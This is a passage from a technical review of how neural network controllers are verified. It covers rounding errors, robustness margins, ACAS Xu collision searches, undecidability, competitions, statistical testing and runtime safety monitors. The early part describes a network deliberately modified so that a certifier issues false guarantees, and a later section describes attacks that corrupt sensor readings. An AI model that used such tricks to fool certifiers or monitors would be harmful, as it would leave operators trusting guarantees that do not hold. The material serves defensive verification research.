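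These networks were built to deceive, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also examines networks that nobody had tampered with. The certifier it tests guarantees that no image within a distance ε of a given one receives a different label. The certifier's own code is formally verified and computes without rounding, but it assumes that the network also computes without rounding. For three ordinary 32-bit networks, Murray found false guarantees only at distances of about two millionths or less. He found none when he attacked the certified test images at the distances people normally use, between 0.14 and 0.3.

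He then added a constant of one million to each neuron in the last hidden layer of one network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, these changes nearly cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The modified network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000. For at least 24 of those, a nearby image received a different label. The Lipschitz constants did not change, so a certifier that ignores rounding cannot distinguish the modified network from the original.

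Murray accounts for the rounding error by bounding it layer by layer, over all inputs within the given distance, and subtracting the bound from the safety margin. In 64-bit arithmetic, the networks he tested lost no guarantees. In 32-bit arithmetic, with some extra measurements before deployment, four of five image classifiers kept at least 98% of their verified accuracy and the fifth kept 77%.

One could simply add a similar bound for a controller to the worst-case approximation error. Exact convergence is harder to guarantee, because rounding can separate the outputs for two inputs by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. The deployed network therefore has no Lipschitz constant, and Fabiani and Goulart's slope condition cannot strictly hold for it. The practical loss is small. In the one-state example, a rounding error of one millionth in the command lets the state stop anywhere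 within 2.5 millionths of zero. Rounding matters more for a Lyapunov check near the target, where the required decrease may be smaller than the error in computing it.

Szász and colleagues expect that verifiers will need strong assumptions about the machine. If the order of operations is fixed and known, a verifier can follow it using the machine's precision and rounding rules. A fixed, known order is easier to arrange for a small controller on a single-threaded chip than for a large network on a graphics processor. They also suggest fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, since its rounding error can be bounded.

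### Proving the code correct

A bound on rounding error holds only if the program evaluates the right formula. An indexing mistake could swap two weights, or a missing check could let the program read outside its memory.

General tools for verifying C programs cannot yet reliably find such errors in neural network code. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ran eight of them on 912 examples, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, a tool gave the correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

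Rounding can make even one line of code lose a property that its formula has. The activation function x/(|x| + 1) always rises with x in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. A proof that assumes the function never falls would not apply to this code.

Writing a machine-checked proof by hand can avoid these limits, but has traditionally taken experts years. The time needed is now falling. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described proofs that its Claude models had written for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, memory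 error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. A small, trusted part of the proof assistant Rocq checked every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

A small network's code is a few loops of multiplications and additions, far simpler than most of these libraries. But besides showing that a controller's code doesn't crash, someone has to state and prove that its command stays within a given distance of the one the network would give in exact arithmetic, and that it arrives in time. Murray's work covers part of the rounding problem for classifiers. He developed his rounding theory in Rocq with the help of Claude Code and ChatGPT, and checked the definitions and theorem statements himself. His certifier is a separate Python program that nobody has verified, so even his theorems don't cover the code that does the certifying.

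The library proofs also rely on a model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. If the real processor behaves differently, the guarantee can fail, just as a stability proof can fail when the plant differs from its model.

### How wrong can the model be?

A *robustness margin* is a set of model errors under which a chosen property still holds. *Explicit robustness margins for discrete-time linear systems with PWA control* considers whether the state stays inside a given set X. For piecewise affine controllers and linear plants, the calculation uses the list of regions:

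1. Fix the control law, but leave the entries of the matrices A and B unknown.
2. At each corner x of each region, insert the command u. The next state Ax + Bu is then linear in the unknown entries.
3. Require each of these next states to lie in X.

If X is a convex polyhedron, checking the corners of each region is enough, because every other state in the region moves to a weighted average of the places its corners move to. These checks give a finite list of linear inequalities, so the margin is a polyhedron in the space of the model's parameters, as *Explicit robustness and fragility margins for linear discrete systems* (2016) describes.

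Let the one-state plant be x⁺ = ax + bu, where the model has a = 1.2 and b = 1, and let X be |x| ≤ 4. At the corner x = 4 the command is −1, so we need 4a − b ≤ 4, or

a ≤ 1 + b/4.

The other corners give weaker conditions for any plant close to the model. If b is correct, a can be as high as 1.25, the faster growth considered earlier. If a is correct, b can be as low as 0.8, so the actuator can lose a fifth of its strength. If both are wrong, their values must together satisfy the inequality. A larger set tolerates less error. For |x| ≤ 4.9, the actuator can lose only 2% of its strength.

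Related work covers other errors. In *Robustness margin for piecewise affine explicit control law*, Koduri, Rodriguez-Ayerbe and Olaru calculate how far the plant's gain can change and how slowly an unmodelled component, such as a motor building up torque, can respond. *Analysis of PWA control of discrete-time linear dynamics* treats a varying transmission delay as a particular kind of model error and looks for the delays under which the state stays in X.

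A *fragility margin* describes the errors that can be tolerated in the controller rather than the plant. *Explicit fragility margins for PWA control laws of discrete-time linear systems* (Nguyen, Olaru and colleagues, 2014) shows that the tolerable errors in the stored gains also form a polyhedron. Suppose a fault changes the middle gain in the example from 0.6 to 0.1. The next state in the middle region is then 1.1x, so the state grows until it crosses the border, where the full-strength command pushes it back. The set |x| ≤ 4 is still invariant, but the state keeps moving between about 1 and 1.83 and never converges to zero. Convergence to zero requires a middle gain between 0.2 and 2.2, assuming the machine clips commands that exceed the limits.

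Engineers who need convergence therefore need a stronger guarantee than an invariant set. *Explicit robustness margin for contractive piecewise affine control laws* requires the state to shrink by a given factor at each step, and finds the model errors under which the state still shrinks by that factor.

The stored borders can be wrong too. *Fragility Margin of PWA Control Laws* calculates how far one border in a binary search tree may move. In the example, the borders at ±5/3 could move inward to about ±0.46 before the controller stops working. If they moved any closer to zero, the full-strength command would push the state at least as far to the other side of zero.

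Flight-control engineers more often use gain and phase margins, which measure how much extra amplification or lag a linear loop can have before it becomes unstable. *Robust Linear Design for Flight Control Systems with Operational Constraints* (2025) and *Control of Linear Dynamical Systems with Operational Constraints* (2026) compute these margins for each combination of active constraints. Both papers treat the combination as fixed during the calculation and drop the constant terms.

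Checking the stability of each region's linear part separately can mislead in either direction. In the example's middle region, the command could be multiplied by anything from 0.33 to 3.67 without loss of stability. In the outer regions, dropping the constant leaves x⁺ = 1.2x, which is unstable, even though the constant command of −1 brings the state back. Conversely, a loop made of stable pieces can be unstable when the state keeps switching between them. A margin based on an invariant set accounts for this switching.

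The corner calculation would work for a ReLU network if an engineer could list its activation regions. A network with millions of regions would produce many millions of inequalities, most of them redundant.

### Wrong or manipulated sensor readings

Suppose the sensor in the one-state example can be wrong by up to 0.5. The controller then applies the command for some reading y between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5.

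The quickest proof uses the law's Lipschitz constant of 0.6, which limits the error in the command to at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. With a disturbance of that size at every state, the earlier formulas give a starting set of |x| < 3.5 and a final set of |x| ≤ 0.75.

Going through the regions gives a much larger starting set:

- If x is above 5/3 + 0.5, or about 2.17, the reading is above 5/3 whatever the error. The command is exactly −1, and the next state, 1.2x − 1, is smaller than x as long as x is below 5.
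- If x lies between −2.17 and 2.17, the command is wrong by at most 0.3. The distance from zero after the step is at most 0.6|x| + 0.3, which is smaller than |x| whenever |x| is above 0.75.
- If x is below −2.17, the first argument applies with the signs reversed.

The state therefore approaches the set |x| ≤ 0.75 from every starting point with |x| < 5, the same starting set as with a perfect sensor. In the saturated regions, the command does not depend on the exact reading, so the sensor error has no effect there. No smaller final set is possible, because a sensor that always reads 0.5 too low holds the state at 0.75.

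The first argument gives no guarantee once the reading can be wrong by 1.11, while the second works for errors up to 3.33.

The proof doesn't depend on why the reading is wrong, so it covers errors caused by an attacker as well as by a faulty sensor, as long as the error stays within the bound. An attacker with full control of the sensor can defeat any controller that relies on it. For example, if the attacker holds the reading at zero, the command is always zero, and a state that starts at 1 passes 5 after nine steps.

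A learned controller benefits from region-by-region reasoning only if its output is constant where the exact law's is. The benefit could be considerable, since the MPC in Li and You's double-integrator example was at a limit in most of the starting set. But a trained network may keep a small slope there. Clipping removes that slope only if the unclipped output is so far beyond the limit that a wrong reading can't bring it back inside.

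Murray and Szász and colleagues report attacks on image classifiers, so their results are only indirect evidence about controllers. One changed label is a failure for a classifier, while one wrong command may not harm a machine. But an attacker can repeat the error at every step, as happens with the low sensor reading. An attacker also has many more inputs to change when a controller works from camera images than when it has one state.

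### ACAS Xu: good answers, unsafe flights

The designers of ACAS Xu first used dynamic programming to compute a table that scores five advisories in each situation: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The table was so large that engineers proposed replacing it with neural networks about a thousandth of its size.

The early ACAS Xu prototype chooses among its 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most verification work on these networks had checked single advisories, such as the one given when another aircraft approaches from straight ahead. A proof that the network advises a turn in that case does not show that the aircraft will turn in time, or that the advisory a second later will not undo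 the turn.

Bak and Tran therefore checked the closed loop. They rounded the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before passing them to the networks, which leaves only finitely many possible inputs. A program can run the network on each without any reasoning about its neurons. They then worked backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all collision states, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, into small sets. The coarsest version had 1,267,200.
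2. For each set and advisory, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded states there, and keep those for which they really give that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, the program has found a complete flight that ends in a collision.

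The program usually found a collision within a minute, even under the favourable assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Replaying the flights without rounding showed that the original networks also fail.

In one flight, a slow aircraft begins to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but too late to avoid a collision. In another, the intruder approaches from behind, and the networks turn the aircraft, which had begun to move clear, back into the intruder's path. In a third, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder passes from −180° to 180°. Both angles represent the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

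Random simulation would have been a poor way to find these flights. An earlier evaluation of the networks used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size for each of two types of flight. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude throughout, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, and in none of them was the protected aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second. The backward search found a collision with that aircraft flying at 882 feet per second. When the difference in altitude changed during the flight, only about one batch in 14 contained a collision.

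The same method can also prove safety. For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, it checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. The proof applies to the system with rounded inputs, and the method checks the distance between aircraft once per second. Bak and Tran suggest that adding the rounding step to the real system could help with certification. The network would then behave like a large table that can be checked completely, but would need only as much memory as a network.

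Their results do not show that the compression caused the collisions, because they did not run the original table on the same flights. The first flight probably needs a longer detection range, as they suggest, rather than a more accurate network.

A hybrid design would keep part of the table. Engineers divide the inputs into boxes and try to prove, for each box, that the network gives only advisories that the table also gives there. The aircraft uses the network in the boxes where the proof succeeds and the stored table in the others. The design saves less memory when the proof fails in more boxes. It also guarantees only agreement with the table, so it would repeat any collision the table allows.

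### What aviation standards ask for

Existing aviation standards, such as DO-178C for software, call for developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. In a neural network, a behaviour such as turning away from an approaching aircraft comes from thousands of trained weights, so no line of code implements that requirement. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed this mismatch and set out what a new standard would need.

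SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been writing that standard in a joint committee since 2019. The standard, named both ARP6983 and ED-324, will give guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that contain machine learning. It is a process standard, so it covers how developers build a component and justify its approval. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft to public comment from August to mid-September 2025. That August, the committee told the US Federal Aviation Administration that it aimed to publish in June 2026, according to the slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The working group's own page had given 31 December 2026 as the target.

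In its non-binding 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate, to show that the training data represent those conditions, and to verify both the trained model and its implementation on the aircraft. These two verification checks correspond to the two sides of the gap between a proof about exact weights and the behaviour of the code.

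A ReLU network with fixed weights always gives the same command for the same input if the processor performs the operations in the same order every time. Developers can make that order a requirement and trace it to the code like any other requirement. EUROCAE describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software, but whether the controllers discussed here are deterministic depends on their implementation.

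## Where does scale defeat a full proof, and what can be guaranteed instead?

Every method of full proof needs time or memory that can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, neurons or states. Hardness theorems show that no method can be fast, or even finish, on every controller, but they don't rule out success on a particular one. Exact checks of imitating networks with about 60 neurons now take minutes to hours, and the full Lyapunov proofs described earlier reach eight dimensions. For controllers that work from camera images, engineers cannot write down the set of inputs that a proof should cover. Engineers can still get weaker guarantees, which cover most starting states, only the constraints, only the next few seconds, or only a smaller controller.

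### What grows, and how fast

| Task | What the program goes through | Worst case is exponential in |
|---|---|---|
| Listing an explicit MPC law | sets of active constraints | constraints, and so the horizon |
| Listing a network's regions | activation patterns | inputs and layers |
| Searching with a mixed-integer program | settings of the yes-or-no variables | neurons, constraints and time steps |
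| Covering the states with samples | sample points | states |
| Bounding a condition over boxes | boxes | states |

Higher precision requires more closely spaced samples, and halving the spacing multiplies their number by 4 with two states and by 64 with six. The four-state reactor already needed 6.4 million samples. Boxes adapt better because they only have to be small where the margin is thin.

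Adding layers makes a network both more useful and harder to check. According to a formula that Karg and Lucia quote, each layer added to a network with two inputs and ten neurons per layer can multiply the number of regions by 25, if the weights are well chosen. Each extra layer adds only 110 stored numbers.

Faster computers help little because, in the worst case, each added neuron doubles the number of settings that a mixed-integer program must check. A computer twice as fast can then check a network with only one more neuron in the same time.

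### No algorithm decides stability in every case

Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis proved in 2001 that no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability for every continuous piecewise affine system with three state variables. Global asymptotic stability means that the state converges to the target from every starting point, and stays close to the target if it starts close. If the formulas may jump at the borders between regions, the problem is undecidable even with two state variables. Proofs of such results usually show that these systems can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer. A program that always decided stability could then decide whether any given computation ever stops, which is impossible.

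The 2001 theorem also covers *saturated linear systems* with any number of states,

x⁺ = sat(Ax),

where sat clips every entry to between −1 and 1. Löfberg used these to prove the result for linear MPC mentioned earlier. Take the plant x⁺ = 2Ax + u and a controller that looks one step ahead, keeps every entry of the next state between −1 and 1, and minimises ‖u‖² + ‖x⁺‖². If z is the next state, then u = z − 2Ax and the cost is

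‖z − 2Ax‖² + ‖z‖² = 2‖z − Ax‖² + 2‖Ax‖².

The last term doesn't depend on z, so the controller picks the permitted z closest to Ax, which is sat(Ax). An algorithm that decided stability for every linear MPC would therefore also decide it for every saturated linear system. This controller has a horizon of one, so the difficulty doesn't require a long horizon. Nor does it require many states, since a second construction needs only three states and six commands.

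ReLU networks can reproduce the same systems, because sat(v) = ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1) − 1. Korda used a small network of this kind in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) to prove that stability is undecidable for linear plants with ReLU controllers.

Smooth models also have this problem. *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Korda, 2026) proves a similar result for plants whose rates of change are polynomials in the state. ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found the proof, and AI models also translated it into the proof-checking language Lean. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) covers convergence from every state when all terms of the polynomials have the same degree. Every stable system of that kind has a certificate, a Lyapunov function of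 a known rational form. But no general method can tell whether a search that has found nothing so far will eventually succeed.

### Checking a network and counting its regions

Checking even one evaluation of a network can be hard. The problem is to decide whether any input in a given set leads to an output in another set, such as a set of forbidden commands. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this problem is NP-complete and remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and simple specifications. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends the hardness result to networks that use only ReLUs.

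A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known algorithm always finds one quickly. The proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a network whose inputs stand for yes-or-no variables and whose output reaches the target value only if those variables satisfy every clause of the puzzle. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

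Larger puzzles have more variables, which adds inputs to the network. If the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, the number of regions grows at most as a power of the number of neurons. With two inputs and three layers, for example, doubling the neurons multiplies the bound by roughly 64. Listing the regions of such a network takes polynomial time, but it can still be too slow in practice if the power is large.

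Counting the regions is hard too. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six different definitions of a region in the literature. One of their small example networks has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions depending on the definition. The largest number counts activation patterns, as in the earlier sections, and the smallest counts pieces on which the output formula changes. They proved two main results:

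- With one hidden layer, a program can decide in polynomial time whether the network has more than one region, but counting them exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all solutions of a logic puzzle. This holds for all six definitions.
- With two or more hidden layers, and regions defined by the output formula, it is NP-hard to decide whether there is more than one region at all. Unless common assumptions in complexity theory are wrong, no polynomial-time algorithm can even estimate the number to within an exponential factor. For activation patterns the first question is easy, because any first-layer neuron that switches somewhere already gives two patterns.

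An engineer therefore can't expect a quick program that always gives the exact length of a region list in advance.

### Why particular controllers can still be certified

All these theorems concern algorithms that must work on every input, so they don't show that any particular controller is impossible to certify. The three-region table in the one-state example is a continuous piecewise affine system, yet its exact region of attraction took only a few lines of algebra to find.

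Counting regions can be much harder in the worst case than in the usual one. Exact counting is #P-hard for a network with a single hidden layer, yet Gaines and Bi counted the regions of their house-price network with a short formula. In the hard cases, the weights are specially arranged so that many switching borders are parallel or meet in the same place.

Löfberg concludes that a general method for deciding stability must sometimes answer "unknown", rely on conditions that are sufficient but not necessary, or run forever on some inputs. The question can be easy for narrower classes. Without constraints, MPC gives a linear loop, whose eigenvalues determine whether it is stable. With suitable terminal conditions, stability follows from the design. Löfberg leaves open whether the problem is still undecidable for plants with a few states and a single command, a class that includes many small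 machines.

*Automatic Synthesis of Piecewise Linear Quadratic Invariants for Programs* (2014) gives some evidence on ordinary systems. In its test on about 1,000 generated systems, each with at most four regions and four states, a program proved about 300 bounded. The generator used small coefficients and made individual regions stable where needed, so these systems were easier to prove bounded than arbitrary ones. The other 700 or so could be unbounded, or bounded without the method being able to prove it.

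It is undecidable whether a piecewise affine system with two state variables ever reaches a given set, but *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability* (2016) studies easier versions of the problem, with limited time and precision, that are decidable. For example, an engineer can ask only whether a drone can hit a wall within the next 50 steps. A program can always answer that question given enough time, but the answer doesn't cover later steps.

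### How far exact checks reach

A mixed-integer program runs faster with tight limits on the range of every neuron's input, such as the −2 and 4 in the earlier example. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, measured how much this helps. They compared several ways to compute the limits, including these three:

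- Pass intervals through the network, which is fast but loose.
- Let every yes-or-no variable take fractional values, and solve two linear programs per neuron.
- Keep the yes-or-no variables, and solve two mixed-integer programs per neuron, which gives the exact range.

Sosnin and Tsay trained networks to imitate an MPC with a horizon of nine, for a plant with four states and two commands. They trained 100 deep networks, with six layers of ten neurons, and 100 wide ones, with a single layer of 60. They gave the solver an hour for each problem, which was to find either the worst-case approximation error or how far the state can get in one chosen direction in four steps.

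| Task and network | Solved with interval limits | Solved with exact limits | Average time to compute exact limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error, deep | 67 of 100 | 73 of 100 | 5 s |
| Worst-case error, wide | 19 of 100 | 25 of 100 | under 1 s |
| Four steps, deep | 76 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 1,126 s |
| Four steps, wide | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 431 s |

Tighter limits on the network barely helped with the worst-case error. Sosnin and Tsay think most of the difficulty there comes from encoding the MPC, which those limits don't affect. On this task, deep networks were much easier to check than wide ones with the same number of neurons.

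On the four-step task with interval limits, the solver finished all 100 of the wide networks but only 76 of the deep ones. The program contains four copies of the network, or 240 neurons. Loose limits get worse with every layer, and the deep networks have six times as many layers as the wide ones, so Schwan and colleagues' advice to prefer depth doesn't suit every check. Exact limits cut the average solving time for deep networks from 996 seconds to 6, but took 19 minutes to compute. Limits from a stronger version of the linear programs took 85 seconds to compute, and the problem then took 272 seconds to solve, so this method is faster for a single direction. An engineer who wants to enclose the reachable states from several sides can reuse the limits, and the exact method takes less time in total for four or more directions.

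### What the verification competitions test

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns ten points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 sets of problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools. α,β-CROWN, the verifier behind many of the Lyapunov proofs described earlier, won both competitions.

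The competition's networks include ACAS Xu, with 300 neurons, as well as vision transformers and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Tools can attempt such large networks because a typical problem concerns one image and small changes to it, so most neurons never switch between active and inactive. A controller has to work at every state in a large set and at every step, so the competition results do not mean that anyone can prove stability for a controller the size of VGG-16.

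For the largest networks, some tools offer probabilistic guarantees instead of full proofs. In 2025, the tool NNV included one such method, which scales better. For neural Lyapunov functions, the α,β-CROWN team reported a new technique that can cut the total running time by more than half. That speedup would not offset the time added by one more state in Kong and colleagues' scaling test, where the five-state case took over 20 times as long as the four-state case.

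Two changes in 2026 matter for control. The new format for properties can describe several uses of the same network, as in a multi-step loop, which the older format could not. The organisers also check counterexamples more strictly. Earlier editions accepted inputs that slightly violated the constraints, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues now allow no tolerance when checking the input and run the network in one fixed software version, though they acknowledge that rounding can still change the verdict in borderline cases.

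A different competition, ARCH-COMP, covers whole control loops and has a category for plants with neural network controllers. Its problems include a quadrotor with twelve states, more than any of the full Lyapunov proofs described earlier cover. But the tools only have to enclose the states that the loop can reach within a fixed time from a given starting set, and do not have to prove convergence.

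### Cameras and foundation models

Some current robot controllers are far outside this range. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

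Controllers that take images as input are hard to verify both because the number of possible images is so large and because realistic images are hard to define. A proof about a plant with six states begins with a set such as "all positions within 10 metres and all speeds below 2 metres per second", which takes a few inequalities to write down. A small grey image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 numbers, and halving the range of each one divides the set of possible images into 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ boxes, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Nearly all of these boxes contain only noise that no camera would ever record. If a verifier finds noise that makes a robot swing its arm, the finding may have no practical meaning. To leave out the noise, the verifier would need a formula, which nobody has, for the images that a camera can produce in rain, at dusk or with a dirty lens.

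One partial remedy is to use a learned model that predicts the image from the state, as in Vincent and Schwager's taxiing aircraft example, but the proof then holds only for images the model can produce. Another is to prove that small changes to recorded images do not change the output much, but this does not cover unrecorded scenes.

Language and robotics models add further obstacles. They usually have billions of parameters, and their attention layers are not piecewise affine, so they cannot be described by a list of regions with an affine law in each. They also take instructions in ordinary language, such as "put the part in the right box", which is not a set of inequalities on the state. Someone would have to define success formally before a verifier could prove anything.

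### Testing random starting states

Statistical validation replaces "for every state" with "for most states". It needs only a simulator and a test that each run either passes or fails. Suppose μ is the true probability that a run passes, and μ̃ is the share that passed in p independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

probability(|μ̃ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2pε²).

For an error of ε = 0.01 and a confidence of 99%, the right side has to be 0.01, which requires about 26,500 runs. This number does not depend on how many states or neurons there are, so the method works for any controller that an engineer can simulate. However, an error of 0.001 takes 100 times as many runs.

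For the 61 successes in 100 episodes, ε is 0.16. If the episodes were independent, the average success rate on those ten tasks is between 45% and 77% with 99% confidence. This range does not apply to other tasks.

In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler, Trimpe and Allgöwer applied the inequality to a network that imitates an MPC. The MPC controls a two-state chemical reactor and tolerates command errors of up to 0.0051. From each random starting state, they simulated the reactor under the network's control until the state reached the terminal set, and compared the network's command with the MPC's at every state along the way. A run passed if the error never exceeded the tolerance.

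Of 34,980 runs, 99.87% passed. Subtracting the margin ε = 0.0087 gives the guarantee that, with 99% confidence, at least 99% of random starting states lead to a stable run that respects all constraints. The network used hyperbolic tangents and so had no regions to list, but the test doesn't need them. The whole procedure, with 1.6 million training samples, took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

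Hoeffding's inequality is simple but gives a loose bound when failures are rare. About 45 of the runs failed, and an exact binomial calculation would bound the failure rate at about 0.2% instead of 1%. If no run fails, 459 runs are enough to show, with 99% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

The statistical guarantee depends on how the engineer draws the starting states. Suppose a controller for the one-state plant fails only when x starts between 4.8 and 4.9. With starting states drawn evenly from −5 to 5, it fails 1% of the time. But a machine that starts in that interval every morning fails every day. The guarantee also doesn't protect against an attacker who can choose the starting state.

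The test can also be hard to pass. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) uses this approach for a robot arm because a given error is hard to guarantee at all states, especially for deep networks. The review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes a 2020 application whose controller had trouble passing at high probability levels, although it worked well in practice and ran 200 times faster than the original. A single state with too large an error fails a whole run, even if the machine would have recovered.

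Karg and Lucia test the behaviour directly. In their version a run passes if it breaks no constraint during the simulated period, however much the network's commands differ from the MPC's. The MPC's model may even be wrong, as long as the simulator is accurate. They also let the data choose where to use the network. From 20,000 runs they computed a safe set of starting states, either an ellipsoid that excludes every failed start or a more flexible shape that may include a few. They then tested each set on new runs:

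| Plant | Safe set | Coverage | Failures inside | Guaranteed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two oscillating masses | ellipsoid | 70.5% | none | 98.5% |
| Two oscillating masses | flexible shape | 98.3% | 1.6% | 96.9% |
| Pendulum on a cart | ellipsoid | 53.3% | none | 97.0% |
| Pendulum on a cart | flexible shape | 83.1% | 1.8% | 95.1% |

Coverage is the share of the exact MPC's successful starting states that the set contains. The confidence is above 99.9% in every case. The ellipsoids contained no failures, so the shortfalls of 1.5% and 3% from 100% are due only to the limited number of runs.

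The guarantee also depends on how a "pass" is defined. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) gives each run half a point for stability and half for respecting the constraints, then bounds the average. An average of 0.99 guarantees only that at least 98% of runs meet both conditions, because the other 2% could each fail one condition.

Pfrommer and colleagues obtain a statistical guarantee without testing the finished controller. They smooth the MPC by replacing its hard limits with penalties that rise steeply near them. If the network matches both the commands and the slopes of the smoothed law along the training runs, its path stays close to the MPC's with high probability over the starting states. Smoothing changes the control law slightly, and the engineer has to assume that training matches the slopes well enough on new runs.

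### Correcting the command

A small optimisation problem between the network and the machine can enforce the constraints at every step. Karg and Lucia's version needs a control invariant set C, within which some permitted command can always keep the state. At each step it replaces the network's command by the closest command û for which

Ax + Bû lies in C and û is within its limits.

If the state starts in C, this problem always has a solution, so the loop always satisfies its constraints. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so the network can be of any size and quality.

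For the one-state plant, C can be the interval |x| ≤ 5. Suppose a badly trained network gives the command −0.2 at x = 4.8. The next state would be 5.56, which is outside C, so the correction changes the command to −0.76 and the state moves to 5. At x = 5, the only permitted command that keeps the state in C is −1, which holds the plant at 5 from then on. The plant satisfies its constraints but never reaches the target. Karg and Lucia leave stability out of their guarantee for this method.

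The correction is much easier to solve than the MPC problem because it has one unknown per command instead of one per command at each step of the horizon. Finding C is the hard part. Karg and Lucia note that methods exist for linear plants with many states, but that the computation can be very challenging. A simpler set takes less memory but leaves out some usable states. If only the commands have limits, C is unnecessary and the correction reduces to clipping.

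A *fallback* is a coarser version of the same idea. In the Simplex architecture, a verified backup controller takes over when the main controller is about to do something unsafe. Only the backup and the switching rule need a proof, so the main controller could even be a language model. The method still needs the plant's state and a model of its motion. Although it can keep a robot's arm within its limits, it cannot detect that the arm has picked up the wrong part.

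### Checking only the states nearby

A machine visits only a tiny part of its state space, so *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) checks a certificate only where the machine might soon be. With 100 grid points per dimension, a full check in six dimensions needs 100⁶, or a trillion, points, while a single path across the same space needs about 100.

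They use a barrier certificate in the form of a ReLU network. While the machine runs, a monitor repeats these steps:

1. Compute a set that contains every state the plant could reach within the look-ahead time, given the limits on the commands.
2. If this set contains no unsafe state, continue.
3. Otherwise, search between the current state and an unsafe one for the edge of the certificate's safe set.
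4. Find the activation region there, and check the barrier condition on it and on its neighbours within the reachable set.
5. If a check fails, warn the machine so that a backup can take over.

The certificate is affine within each activation region, so for a linear plant each check is a small set of linear inequalities. The search finds neighbouring regions by flipping one neuron at a time, as do methods that list the regions of a whole network, but it stops at the edge of the reachable set. The monitor does not use the controller's internals.

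The proof must cover the monitor's timing. If the monitor reads the state every ε seconds and has to guarantee the next h seconds, it must look ahead h + 2ε seconds and finish each check within ε seconds.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on one satellite approaching another, a system with six states and a reading every 0.1 seconds. A full check of the certificate took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for four layers. For eight layers of 16, it gave no result within two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead. It also showed that the certificate the full check could not decide was wrong. Among 323 random runs, it found violations in 5 with a 4-second lookahead and in 164 with a 20-second lookahead.

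The guarantee covers only the near future. Nobody knows before a mission whether the monitor will trigger the backup during it, and if the state is already close to leaving the safe set, the backup may come too late. A longer look-ahead gives more warning, but it also enlarges the reachable set, so the monitor may flag states that the satellite would never have visited. Near the edge of the certificate, the monitor may have to check many regions. The reported times are averages, but the proof requires every check to finish on time.

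### Distilling a large policy into a small one

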